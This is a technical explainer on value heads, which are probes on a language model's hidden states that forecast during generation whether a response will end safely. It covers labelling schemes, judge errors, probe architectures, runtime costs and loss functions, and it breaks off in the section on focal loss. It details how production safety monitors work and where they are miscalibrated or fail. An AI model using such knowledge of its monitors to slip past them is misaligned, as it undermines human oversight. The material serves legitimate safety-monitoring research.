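# Value heads on hidden states: predicting the safety of a response while it is being written

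## What a value head estimates

A value head is a small neural network that reads a language model's internal state while the model is writing and estimates how likely the finished response is to be safe. It gives a number between 0 (unsafe) and 1 (safe) at every step, from the end of the prompt to the last word. This is useful because a filter on the prompt runs before there is any response to judge, and a filter on the finished response runs only after the whole response is written. If a chat product shows words as they appear, the operator must either hold the text back until that final check is over or show users unchecked text, as Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues point out in *Predict, Don't React* (2026).

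### Tokens and hidden states

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The prefix is the prompt plus the part of the response written so far. The model uses the prefix to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary and for a special marker that ends the response. A sampling procedure picks one token and appends it, and the model runs again on the longer prefix. The probability of a whole response is therefore the product of its next-token probabilities, including the one for the end marker. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (Re, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) sets out this factorisation. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same process as a tree. The prompt is the root, each possible next token is a branch, and the finished responses are the leaves, though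 the whole tree is too large to draw.

Most current language models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. For each token, each layer computes a vector, typically a few thousand numbers long, and passes it to the next layer. This vector is the token's hidden state at that layer. It depends only on that token and the ones before it, so Ant Group's *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) can assign a risk score to every position while the response is being written. The model computes its next-token probabilities from the top layer's hidden state.

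Reading hidden states takes little extra computation because the model has to compute them anyway. The only added work is running the small network on top, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) explain in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a study of networks that look for cyberattack requests in prompts rather than for harm in responses. Ant Group measured an overhead below 0.5% during generation in its own serving software. The hidden states are already available only when the head reads the model that is writing the response. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) feeds complete prompts and responses to Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and reads layer 48; if another model wrote the text, this setup requires an extra pass through a 32-billion-parameter model. A token that the model has only considered also has no hidden state yet. Getting one takes another step of computation, which matters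 a good deal when a decoder compares several possible next tokens.

A hidden state computed to predict the next token can also carry information about the rest of the response. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested this on eight open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They recorded hidden states at the end of the prompt, let the model answer, and trained small networks to predict features of the whole answer from those states, such as its length, which animal would appear in a story, or which option the model would pick in a multiple-choice question after explaining its reasoning. The networks did clearly better than guessing on all six tasks. For two of the tasks, the researchers also tested the networks on hidden states from within the response. Accuracy fell in the middle and recovered near the end, but part of that dip may have occurred because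 they had trained the networks on prompt states.

None of the six features was safety, but *ForeSight* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses the hidden states that follow a response's first token to predict whether the finished response will be harmful. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the HarmEval benchmark, it reports an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms, out of 100) of 78.5. The best comparison system, which read the prompt and the first ten tokens as text, scored 70.0. The data include only responses on which three judge models agreed, so the hard borderline cases are missing. Even so, the hidden state plainly contains information about the response's safety early on.

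### The definition of value

Let x be the prompt, y₁…yₜ the first t tokens of the response, and r(x, Y) the safety score of a finished response Y. In practice the score comes from a judge, a separate model that labels finished responses. The value of a prefix is

V(x, y₁…yₜ) = E[ r(x, Y) | x, y₁…yₜ ],

the average final score over all the ways in which the base model could continue, each weighted by its probability. "Base model" here means the model that writes the response, with its ordinary sampling and no steering. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, use this definition with labels that are either 0 or 1. The average of a quantity that is always 0 or 1 is just the share of ones, so in their setting V is a probability: the chance that the response ends up safe, given what is already on the page. Before the first token it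 is the chance that the model answers this prompt safely. After the end marker there is nothing left to average and V equals the label.

With a graded score, the definition still works, but the value can no longer be read as a probability. A value of 0.5 could mean that half of the endings are fine and half are very bad, or that every ending is somewhere in between.

One could estimate V by sampling a hundred continuations of the prefix to the end (each is called a rollout), having the judge label them, and counting the safe ones. This would be too slow for a chat service to do at every token while a user waits. A value head is a fast substitute. It is a network that developers train in advance, on labelled responses, to give roughly the number the rollouts would give.

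The value of a prefix depends on the base model, its sampling settings and the judge, so the same words can have a different value if any of these changes. Published systems make different choices. Kavumba and colleagues, for instance, draw their continuations from a pool of four Llama and Qwen models. They estimate the expected harmfulness of a response, so 1 minus their estimate is a safety score, but it is averaged over the four models and would match the value for any particular base model only by chance. They use a pool because their guard reads text and is meant to work alongside any model. That reason doesn't apply to a head that reads one model's hidden states.

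### A small tree

Suppose that a prompt has value 0.8 and that the base model has only two possible first tokens, A and B. It picks A with probability 0.25, and the value is then 0.5. It picks B with probability 0.75, and the value is then 0.9. In a thousand responses to the prompt, the expected counts are:

| First token | Value after it | Responses | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 250 | 125 | 125 |
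| B | 0.9 | 750 | 675 | 75 |

Weighting the two values by their probabilities gives 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.125 + 0.675 = 0.8, which is also the value at the prompt. The results must match because sorting the responses by first token doesn't change the number of safe ones, which is still 800.

Token A opens a quarter of the responses and 125 of the 200 unsafe ones, so a low value at A is a useful warning. But half of the responses that begin with A are safe, and a system that banned A would change those 125 responses unnecessarily.

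### Why the value does not drift

The value of every unfinished prefix, like that of the root of the tree, equals the average of the values one token later, weighted by the base model's own probabilities. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024) derive this from the law of total probability in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*. The average change in a single step is therefore zero. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. The usual example, which *Martingale Foresight Sampling* (2026) also gives, is a fair game, where a player's expected holdings after the next round equal their current holdings.

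The value of an individual response still changes as it is written, and with a 0/1 label it must finish at 0 or 1. In the example, the 800 responses that will end safely have an average value of 0.8375 after the first token, and the 200 that will end badly have an average of 0.65. The gap between these averages widens as the text grows. The rises and falls cancel only when averaged over all the responses.

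Later changes in the value also limit how accurate an early forecast can be. *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that, when a final outcome is estimated from a partial generation, the expected squared error from stopping early equals the expected sum of the squared changes that would have followed. In the small tree, a perfect forecast of 0.8 at the prompt has an expected squared error of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. After one token, the expected error is 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.09 = 0.13. The first token therefore reduces the expected error by 0.03, and the rest of the response accounts for the remaining 0.13. So a head can estimate the value exactly and still look mediocre when its early scores are compared with final labels.

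Re and colleagues use the same property to estimate averages over a model's outputs. Their method starts with a guess made at the prompt and adds a correction at each token, equal to the expected change in the guess over the next step. If the guess is the exact value, every correction is zero and the starting guess is the answer, with no sampling error. They note that the exact value is generally unavailable, as it also is to anyone training a value head.

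The martingale property depends on two conditions. First, the tokens must be sampled from the base model's own probabilities. A decoder that favours B over A raises the average value, as steering is meant to do. Second, the value must be exact. Einbinder and colleagues warn that a learned estimate may lose the martingale property, and with it a guarantee that they prove for the true value. Even when there is no drift, the head may predict poorly. A head that returned 0.8 for every prefix of every response in the example would not drift before the last step, when comparison with the labels would reveal its errors.

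### Harmful so far, or harmful in the end?

Systems that score unfinished text either detect whether the text so far is already harmful or forecast whether the finished response will be. A value head, by definition, does forecasting, though papers do not always distinguish it from detection.

Kavumba and colleagues illustrate the difference with the partial response "To build a bomb, first you must". A detector may reasonably pass this because it contains no instructions. A forecaster should give it a low safety value if the likely continuations are harmful. With a base model that tends to stop here and refuse, the same words would have a high value, but the detector's answer would not change.

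The disagreement is mostly in this direction because once a response contains harmful instructions, later text cannot remove them. A judge that reads the whole response will normally still mark it unsafe, unless the judge is lenient enough to accept a retraction.

The value also differs from the harmfulness of the prompt. A model may refuse a dangerous request, as Wang and colleagues observe, and may give a dangerous answer to an innocent-looking rewording of it. A dangerous request to a model that reliably refuses has a value close to 1.

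Confusing detection with forecasting makes evaluations misleading. Ant Group trains a detector, whose response score measures the risk of the text up to the current token. Its benchmark, SingStreamBench, has a core set of 210 manually checked examples. The labels mark the sentence at which a response first becomes unsafe, and everything before it counts as safe. Some examples start with a safe opening that could also precede something unsafe, then continue safely, to test that the guard raises no alarm. This is a sensible test of a detector, but a correct forecaster could do badly on it. An opening that leads to harm six times in ten has a value of 0.4 however a particular example continues, and a warning on that opening counts as an error whether or not harm follows. Scores from detection and forecasting tests should not go into one ranking.

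Some targets fall in between. *AERIC* (2026) monitors dialogue whose harm is implicit. It reads the generator's hidden states without an additional pass through the model and forecasts hazards over a short horizon, so its output need not equal the probability of a safe ending.

### Where the idea came from

Researchers were predicting the final score of unfinished text before chatbot safety became a concern. In *Learning to Decode for Future Success*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2017) trained a function Q to predict some property of a complete output from a partial one, and they compared it to the network that evaluates board positions in the Go program AlphaGo. Their version for controlling length was a head on hidden states, with two non-linear layers and a linear output. It read the state of a recurrent network (the design that preceded transformers) and predicted how many words remained.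 It was trained on replies in a dialogue dataset rather than the model's own outputs, so it estimated the remaining length of those replies, which is slightly different from a value under the base model.

*FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) uses a predictor that explicitly estimates, from a prefix, whether the complete text will have some attribute, such as formality. The decoder multiplies each next-token probability by that estimate. In one test, GPT2-Medium had to finish rhyming couplets from Shakespeare's sonnets in correct metre. It never succeeded unaided, but succeeded 44% of the time with FUDGE. When asked to rhyme with "fear", the system added "pretty" after the seventh syllable, which put "clear" on the tenth, where the rhyme belonged. FUDGE's predictors read the text itself. A rival method whose predictors read GPT-2's top hidden layer scored zero, which was limited early evidence against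 using hidden states. Yang and Klein suspected that metre and rhyme were hard to extract from that layer.

Mudgal and colleagues then connected this line of work to the value function of reinforcement learning. They proved, under regularity assumptions, that FUDGE's training method leads to a stationary point of the ideal objective (fitting the true value) if the training responses come from the base model. Harmlessness was part of one of the rewards they tested; the others included response length and summary quality. Their scorer was a separate language model, fine-tuned from PaLM 2-XXS, so it needed more compute than a head would.

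*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) combined a safety objective with a critic that reads hidden states. Its system, InferenceGuard, trains a small critic on the language model's internal states and a running count of how much of a "safety budget" the response has left. The critic's target combines task performance and safety. It penalizes doing the task badly, with a large penalty once the budget runs out. Einbinder and colleagues returned to the simpler target of the probability that a response ends safely. Their head is a three-layer network that estimates this probability from a hidden state. They trained it for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-4-E4B, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the judge.

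## Collecting responses and labelling their prefixes

A value head has to score unfinished responses, but a judge labels only finished ones, so training requires a rule that turns the label on a whole response into a target for each prefix. The table lists the four rules in use, where r is the outcome label (1 for safe, 0 for unsafe), M is the number of rollouts, and p(z) is the base model's probability for the next token z.

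| Rule | Target for a prefix | Work for one response | Average error as an estimate of the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the outcome label | r, at every token | One judge call | None, if the base model wrote the response |
| Sample rollouts | Safe rollouts ÷ M | M rollouts and M judge calls for each labelled prefix | None, if the base model writes the rollouts |
| Bootstrap | Sum over z of p(z) × the head's own estimate after z; r at the end marker | One judge call, plus the head's estimates for possible next tokens | The average error that the head makes one token later |
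| Mark the onset of harm | 1 before the harmful text begins, 0 from there on | Human annotation, or rollouts and further checks | Large wherever clean text usually leads to harm |

### Copying the outcome label

Copying needs the fewest judge calls of any rule, since one call on a 200-token response yields 200 training examples. However, each example's target looks badly wrong on its own. In the small tree of the previous section, token A has a value of 0.5, yet every response that begins with A gives it a target of either 0 or 1.

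The targets are right on average, and a head trained on them learns the average. Suppose that the head outputs v for a prefix whose value is V. Over the base model's continuations, the expected squared error is

E[(v − r)²] = (v − V)² + V(1 − V).

The second term comes from the spread of the labels and doesn't depend on v, so the error is smallest at v = V. For token A, with 125 labels of 1 and 125 of 0, the error is smallest when the head outputs 0.5. Cross-entropy, the more usual loss for 0/1 labels, is also smallest at v = V. The same idea underlies Mudgal and colleagues' theorem on FUDGE's training method, which shows that, in expectation, training on copied labels moves the head in the same direction as training on the true values would.

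Kavumba and colleagues object that copying a response's label to its prefixes marks openings such as "I" or "The" as unsafe whenever they occur in an unsafe response. This is true of individual examples, but safe responses that begin with the same words supply the opposite label. The objection is stronger later in a response, where almost every prefix occurs only once in the data and so has a single 0/1 label. There the head must generalise from prefixes with similar hidden states, and with too little data it may memorise the label instead.

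### Responses from other sources

The derivation holds only if the base model wrote the continuations. If they came from another source, a head trained on the copied labels learns the share of that source's continuations that end safely.

Even selecting from the base model's own responses can distort the target. Unsafe responses are usually rare, so a developer might balance the training set by keeping all 200 unsafe responses from the tree and only 200 of the 800 safe ones. About 31 safe responses and 125 unsafe ones would then start with token A, and the head would learn a value of 0.2 for A instead of 0.5. For B it would learn 0.69 instead of 0.9. The developer can reverse this distortion because the selection divided the odds of a safe ending by four at every prefix. No such correction exists for responses by another model, which may refuse where the base model complies. If the other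 model always recovered after A, the head would learn a value of 1 there.

Developers still often train on text that the monitored model did not write. According to *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026), developers of probes (small classifiers on hidden states) almost always use synthetic conversations written by an off-the-shelf language model, because labelled examples are scarce for the behaviours that most need monitoring. Ant Group combines public datasets with synthetic prompts and responses, then runs the text through the base model to obtain hidden states. The head therefore learns from the base model's hidden states, but on responses that the base model did not write.

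Ant Group also pairs each unsafe prompt with both harmful responses and refusals, so that its probe cannot infer the safety of a response from the prompt. This is sensible for a detector of harmful text, but a value head trained by copying labels would lose useful information, because the base model's refusal rate on a prompt largely determines the value for that prompt.

Papernotes' *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation*, a summary of an ACL 2026 paper, reports that probes trained on off-policy data generalise well for behaviour that is evident in the text and much less well for deception or sycophancy. Harmful instructions are mostly evident in the text, so the result is encouraging for probes that detect them. But a value head has to estimate how often one particular model will go on to write such instructions, which is more demanding than recognising them.

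### Sampling rollouts from each prefix

Rollouts give a less noisy target than a copied label. The fraction of safe endings among M rollouts equals the prefix's value V on average, with a standard error of √(V(1 − V)/M). At V = 0.5, the standard error is 0.5 for a copied label, which is the case M = 1, and about 0.18 for eight rollouts. With eight rollouts, roughly one in seven such prefixes will get a target of 0.25 or less, and as many will get 0.75 or more. Sixteen rollouts reduce the standard error to 0.125, and a hundred reduce it to 0.05.

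A small number of rollouts will often miss rare harm. If one continuation in a hundred is unsafe, eight rollouts will all be safe 92% of the time, and the target will then be exactly 1.

The fraction alone also doesn't show how many rollouts it is based on. Six safe endings out of eight and 75 out of 100 both give 0.75, but the standard errors are about 0.15 and 0.04. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026), which scores partial solutions to problems with a checkable answer, treats the probability of success as unknown and the sampled continuations as limited evidence about it. The same approach would suit safety labels, because a loss that uses the counts gives more weight to prefixes with more rollouts.

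Rollouts require a lot of computation. Eight rollouts from every prefix of a 200-token response come to 1,600 continuations. If they average 100 tokens, the base model must generate 160,000 tokens to label one response. The same amount of generation would produce 800 new responses of 200 tokens, each with a copied label, and would need half as many judge calls. When the base model can write all the training text, copying therefore gives far more variety for the same computation. Rollouts are more useful when the prefixes come from somewhere else, such as a public dataset or a decoder that is already steering, because the target is correct for any prefix as long as the base model writes the rest.

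Labelling every token also appears unnecessary. Kavumba and colleagues drew 16 rollouts per labelled prefix, four from each of four models, and only for unsafe prompts. When they labelled only the first token and every eighth token after it, their guard's average F1 score on responses was 81.9, the same as with their much denser reference schedule. Labelling every fourth token gave 81.1, but since more labels should not hurt, differences of this size are probably noise.

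The choice of model for the rollouts mattered more. In the same experiments, a guard trained only on rollouts from Llama 3 8B flagged 93.8% of unsafe test responses by the end of their first unsafe sentence, compared with 85.9% for a guard trained only on rollouts from Qwen2.5 7B. Kavumba and colleagues advise against generating rollouts with models that refuse too often, because refusals hide risk. But a value head for one base model needs that model's own rollouts, including its refusals.

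They also tried using the most harmful of the 16 rollouts as the target instead of the average. On-time flags rose from 92.6% to 95.1%, but false alarms on a set of safe responses with alarming vocabulary rose from 4.5% to 6.8%. This target no longer estimates the value. At a prefix with a value of 0.9, at least one of 16 rollouts will be unsafe 81% of the time, so the worst-case rule would usually mark a fairly safe prefix as unsafe.

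### Bootstrapping from the next token

Mudgal and colleagues train CD-Q, the Q-learning variant of Controlled Decoding, with a rule based on the no-drift property of the value. The target at the end marker is the outcome label. The target at every other token is the weighted average of the head's current estimates for the possible next tokens, and training treats this average as a constant when it updates the head.

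CD-Q needs no rollouts, and its training responses can come from any source. The label of a finished text depends only on the text, and the calculation uses the base model's next-token probabilities.

However, the head's own errors enter its training targets. If it currently gives token A a value of 0.6 instead of 0.5 and is right about B, the target at the prompt is 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.825 instead of 0.8. At the start of training, only the targets at the end markers are reliable, and this information has to spread back to the beginning of the response. If the training text comes from a source other than the base model, the sum also includes tokens to which the base model gives high probability but which never occur in that text, so the head can only extrapolate their values. Mudgal and colleagues cite a convergence proof for a modified version of the procedure, but not for the simple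 version they use.

The sum also takes a lot of compute for a head that reads hidden states, because each possible next token needs its own step through the base model. A developer can sum over only the few most likely tokens, which leaves out some of the probability, or sample a single token from the base model, which brings back some noise.

### Marking where harmful text begins

Marking where harm begins in a response produces labels for detection, but the best-documented procedure finds that point with rollouts. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes the training data for Qwen3Guard-Stream, a guard that labels each token as safe, controversial or unsafe. The Qwen team started with responses that each had a single label. They cut every unsafe or controversial response after each token, had a varied group of language models continue it, and judged the completed texts with the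 generative version of Qwen3Guard. A token passed this rollout test if at least 85% of its continuations were judged unsafe or controversial. The team chose that threshold because it agreed well with human annotations in pilot experiments.

Language models sometimes produce harmful continuations regardless of the preceding token, and in those cases using rollouts alone would attribute the harm to harmless words. In a second test, a much larger model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, therefore judged the prefix by itself and was told not to predict what came next. The first token to pass both tests marked the onset. That token and all later ones were given the label of the whole response, and all earlier ones were labelled safe.

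So the procedure estimates something close to a value and then discards most of that information. A clean prefix that leads to harm in 95% of continuations has a value of 0.05 under those models, but it is labelled "safe" if the large model detects nothing harmful in the text so far. A head trained on these labels will learn to recognise harm once it has appeared.

Sampling error can also move the onset. If 75% of continuations are unsafe at each token in a stretch of text, which is below the cut-off, each token would still pass the rollout test about one time in five with 16 rollouts. Among ten such tokens, at least one would pass 89% of the time. Because the rule picks the first token that passes, the rollout test tends to place the onset too early, and the second test has to correct this.

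Human annotators also have trouble marking exactly where a response becomes unsafe. For its test data, the Qwen team asked annotators to mark only the first unsafe sentence, citing low agreement on single tokens, and dropped responses on which the annotators still disagreed. Ant Group considers labelling every prefix with rollouts too compute-intensive and instead uses a loss that spreads one response label unevenly over the tokens.

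### Why reward models misjudge unfinished text

Many developers already have a reward model, a network that scores finished responses, and could apply it to each prefix without training anything new. Such a model usually learns from pairs of responses by minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss, −log σ(s(winner) − s(loser)), where s is the score and σ turns the difference into a probability.

Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that a model trained with this loss on whole responses may give any score to a partial one, because the loss constrains only the score of the complete text. In their example, a reward model gives 0 to every prefix and the full reward at the last token. It ranks finished responses perfectly, but a decoder guided by it behaves exactly like the base model until the last token.

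The theorem describes what the loss permits, but trained networks may do better. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) compared partial and final scores on 50 prompts from HH-RLHF, a dataset of preferences about helpful and harmless replies, and found correlations that rose steadily as the text grew. Some of that rise is automatic, since the partial text gradually becomes the final one. Experiments by Rashid and colleagues also suggest that scores on prefixes carry some useful signal. On a summarisation task, ARGS, a decoder that applies a whole-response reward model to prefixes, reached an average reward of 1.57, while Controlled Decoding, whose scorer is trained on prefixes, reached only 0.32. However, even a prefix reward that correlates strongly with the final reward is not a probability that the response will end safely.

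Rashid and colleagues propose training the reward model on pairs of prefixes, labelling each pair with the preference between the full responses. With greedy decoding in both cases, this raised the average reward on summarisation from 1.57 to 2.06. On HH dialogue, the task closest to safety, their method scored −0.88 and ARGS scored −0.97, with standard errors near 0.19, so there was no clear difference.

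Their remedy is label copying in pairwise form, and it also depends on the source of the data. With unlimited data, the scores give the probability that one prefix ends in the preferred response, under the distribution that produced the preference dataset. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) argues that such datasets usually contain only one or a few continuations of each prefix, so a prefix that happens to have only mediocre continuations can outrank one that leads to the best response. Such a ranking could be correct for a value, which is an average over endings, if it were based on many continuations from the base model, but with only one or two it is due to chance. *From Outcomes to Processes* (2025) still trains on partial responses but uses a whole-response reward model as a reference, so that making partial scores consistent doesn't reduce their agreement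 with human preferences.

### The data for value-filtered decoding

To train their value head, Einbinder and colleagues use 5,000 prompts per dataset. They sample 24 responses to each prompt for HH-RLHF (120,000 responses) and 16 for two other public safety datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and BeaverTails (80,000 responses each). The judge labels each response once, and they copy that label to all of its tokens.

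Sampling several responses to each prompt helps most near the start of a response. At the end of the prompt, 24 copied labels are equivalent to 24 rollouts, with a standard error of 0.10 at a value of 0.5. As the responses diverge, each exact prefix soon has only one label. Unsafe examples are also relatively scarce. About 86% of responses in the held-out HH-RLHF data were safe, and at that rate the 120,000 training responses would include about 17,000 unsafe ones.

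The judge is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, given a long instruction. It must consider only the answer, not how harmful the question is. An answer counts as unsafe if it contains an explicit slur, even one quoted to condemn it, or specific information about criminals' tactics, even in advice on prevention. Einbinder and colleagues revised the instruction repeatedly after inspecting the results. On a balanced random sample of 280 examples, they agreed with the judge on 256, or 91.4%. Sampling error alone leaves a range of roughly 88% to 94%. Outside annotators might agree with the judge less often, because they didn't write its instruction.

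### How label errors limit the head

A head trained on a judge's labels estimates the probability that the judge will call the finished response safe, so its safety predictions include the judge's errors as well as its own.

Random errors do limited damage. Suppose that the judge labels a safe response unsafe with probability a, and an unsafe response safe with probability b, regardless of what the response contains. With enough data, the head will learn

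b + (1 − a − b)V

instead of V. If both error rates are 8.6%, a true value of 1 becomes 0.914 and a true value of 0 becomes 0.086. The order of the prefixes stays the same, so the head can still tell safer from less safe, but its numbers no longer mean what they seem to. A reading of 0.9 would correspond to a true value of about 0.98.

A balanced sample can also make the labels look more accurate than they are in ordinary data. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 responses are truly unsafe and the judge errs on 8.6% of each kind. It will correctly mark 91 responses as unsafe and wrongly mark another 77, so nearly half of the "unsafe" labels are mistakes. Far fewer of them would be mistakes if most of the judge's errors were unsafe responses marked as safe. Einbinder and colleagues report only the total of 24 disagreements, not how many were of each kind.

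Systematic errors are worse, because more data only teaches the head to reproduce them. Under the rule on slurs, for example, a head will probably learn to give a low value to a response that is about to quote a slur to explain why it is offensive. The main safety results won't expose such an error, because the same judge scores the finished responses in those tests. The judge, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, also scores its own responses when it is the base model.

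Different judges can disagree widely. The Qwen team tested Qwen3-4B, with visible reasoning turned off, on mostly harmful prompts. Qwen3-235B rated 47.5% of the responses safe, while WildGuard, a dedicated safety classifier, rated 64.7% safe. Two value heads that each predicted their own judge perfectly would therefore differ by 17 percentage points in their average value at the prompt.

Developers can reduce label noise by asking several judges. Ant Group has multiple large models label its uncertain cases repeatedly and discards those on which they disagree about safety. The remaining labels are cleaner, but the discarded cases are rarely a random sample. Suppose 70 of 100 rollouts from a prefix are safe, and the judges disagree about 5 of the safe ones and 15 of the unsafe ones. Discarding those 20 leaves 65 safe rollouts out of 80, which raises the target from 0.70 to 0.81. Developers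 can instead keep the disputed rollouts and label each with the share of judges who call it safe, though this makes the target softer.

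## Choosing the hidden states, the network and the loss

The labels give each prefix a target. The head's accuracy in predicting that target depends on which hidden states it takes as input, what kind of network it uses, and how the training loss weights different tokens. The loss needs the most care, because several common losses train the head to predict something other than the value even when every label is correct.

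### Which layers to read

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so it produces 32 hidden states for every token. Many developers use only the last one. *ShieldHead* (Xuan, Mao and colleagues, 2025), for example, attaches a safety classifier to it. This is convenient, but the last layer is specialised for choosing the next token and may have lost information that earlier layers held.

To test how the number of layers affects its detector, SingProbe, Ant Group trained the same kind of probe on 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 layers of a frozen base model. It measured the AUC, the chance that a random unsafe response gets a worse score than a random safe one (0.5 is guessing). The AUC for responses was 0.9648 with the last layer alone and 0.9677 with three layers, and no setting exceeded 0.9684. On streaming tests, the AUC rose from 0.9767 with one layer to 0.9823 with three. Hallucination detection gained more, from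 0.7750 to 0.7963. Ant Group chose three layers, one each from the shallow, middle and deep parts of the model, because adding more made the probe bigger and slower for almost no gain.

The last layer is therefore nearly enough for safety detection. The experiment varied the number of layers but did not compare single layers, so a middle layer might do better alone than the last one. It also did not test forecasting, which depends on what the model is about to write, and that information may be in different layers. Trying a few layers takes little extra compute, because one pass through the base model produces the hidden states of all of them.

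### Linear, feed-forward and attention networks

The table compares three heads for a model whose hidden states contain 4,096 numbers, as those of Llama-3.1-8B do.

| Head | Input | Weights | What it can combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | One hidden state | 4,097 | Features that each have a fixed effect |
| Three-layer network (Einbinder and colleagues) | One hidden state | 33.6 million | Features whose effects depend on one another |
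| Attention block (SingProbe) | Hidden states from three layers, for this token and earlier ones | 8.13 million | Features of different tokens |

A linear probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight and adds up the results and a constant. The sum z is the logit, and the score is σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which lies between 0 and 1. Each feature moves the logit by the same amount in every context. Suppose exact quantities are a bad sign in an answer about explosives and a good sign in one about first aid. A linear probe can't score the quantities differently in the two answers unless the base model's hidden states already have a separate direction for the combination of exact quantities and topic.

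A linear probe separates safe from unsafe hidden states with one flat boundary. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes two more flexible boundaries. Adding a non-linear layer before the probe lets the boundary curve, and using a set of probes that flags a token when any one of them fires encloses the safe states in a many-sided shape. The study mostly compared a single linear probe with a set of 16 non-linear ones, and the two gave similar trade-offs between harmfulness and general ability. Although the study used the probes to train language models rather than to steer them, this result is a reason to try the linear probe first.

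Linear probes are already used in production. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes one that reads a model's intermediate layers to detect harmful content while the response is being written. According to Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, such a probe screens all of Claude's traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier, and the whole system adds about 1% to the compute used. The probe need not be very precise because the second classifier can clear false alarms, whereas a value head that rejects tokens on its own has no second classifier to correct it.

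Einbinder and colleagues use a larger network. Two layers each turn 4,096 numbers into another 4,096, the first followed by a tanh function and the second by a ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero), and a third layer reduces the result to a single logit. The number of weights is

4,096 × 4,096 + 4,096 × 4,096 + 4,096 × 1 = 33,558,528,

or 33,566,721 with one additive constant per output. This is about 0.5% of the size of a 7-billion-parameter base model. Such a network can represent almost any smooth function of the hidden state, including the example of the quantities. It can also memorise copied labels. Einbinder and colleagues allow up to 100 passes through the data but stop after three without improvement.

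SingProbe's attention block uses information from earlier tokens. For each token, it computes a query, compares it with the keys of the tokens so far, and uses the resulting weights to average their values. It then adds this average to the query, normalises the sum and applies a linear classifier. The head can therefore detect that a reassuring sentence follows a dangerous one even if the base model has not carried that information forward. But it must store keys and values for earlier tokens, so its memory use grows with the length of the text.

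The SingProbe head is smaller than the three-layer network, even though it reads three times as many numbers per token. Its size also grows more slowly with the length of the hidden states. For Llama-3.2-1B, whose hidden states are half as long as those of Llama-3.1-8B, the head has 4.2 million weights, about half as many as for the larger model. Halving the width of the three-layer network would cut its number of weights to a quarter.

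A simpler way to use earlier tokens is to pool them. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes linear probes that average the hidden states over all tokens before scoring. This average changes slowly late in a response. After 150 harmless tokens, a 20-token harmful passage makes up only 12% of the tokens averaged.

Adding layers to the head helped somewhat in the one detailed test. Xuan and colleagues trained ShieldHead on Llama-3.1-8B with one to six layers. The average F1 score on two sets of responses was 78.7 with one layer, 82.1 with two, 81.7 with three, 83.8 with four and 83.5 with six. But even their one-layer version has about 33 million weights, which is 0.416% as many as the base model and about as many as Einbinder and colleagues' whole network. So the test compares large heads with very large ones and doesn't show how much worse a linear probe would score. Small differences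 between the scores are also hard to trust, because the paper gives two averages, 79.7 and 81.7, for what appears to be the same Llama-based head.

### The running cost

Ant Group measured how much SingProbe slows Ling-3.0-flash, a model with 124 billion parameters, using prompts of 8,192 tokens and responses of 1,024. The time between tokens rose by 0.18% with one request at a time and by 0.45% with 32 at once, averaged over eight rounds. Also running the probe on the prompt delayed the first token by roughly 1 to 2%, although at some loads the measurements varied by more than that.

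The head takes up a larger share of the time per token when the base model is small. Xuan and colleagues report 48 milliseconds per token for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.4 milliseconds for ShieldHead, or 0.8% of the model's time. All these figures are for scoring tokens that the model has already chosen. Scoring candidate tokens requires extra steps of the base model, which take far more time than the head.

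### Cross-entropy

For an outcome label r and a score p, the cross-entropy loss is

−r log p − (1 − r) log(1 − p).

It is the natural default because, as the previous section noted, its average over copied labels is smallest when the prediction equals the value. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* fits its probes with a loss that lacks this property, the hinge loss, which penalises scores on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. The score that minimises the average hinge loss shows only whether a safe ending is more likely than an unsafe one, which is enough to raise an alarm but not to estimate the value.

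Cross-entropy gives the value only if every token counts equally. Einbinder and colleagues average the loss over the tokens of each response and then over the responses, so a token in a 50-token response counts four times as much as one in a 200-token response. Suppose that a prefix leads half the time to a 50-token refusal and half the time to a 200-token harmful answer. Its value is 0.5, but cross-entropy averaged in this way would teach the head 0.8:

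(1/50) ÷ (1/50 + 1/200) = 0.8.

Ant Group also normalises the loss within each response, so that long responses do not dominate training. This is a mistake for a value head if length and safety are related, as they are when refusals are short. Dividing the summed loss by the total number of tokens in the training set avoids the problem.

### Focal loss for rare unsafe responses

Because unsafe responses are scarce, most of the training signal comes from tokens that the head already scores well. Einbinder and colleagues use focal loss to shift attention to the others. It multiplies the cross-entropy by two factors:

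α × qᵞ × cross-entropy.

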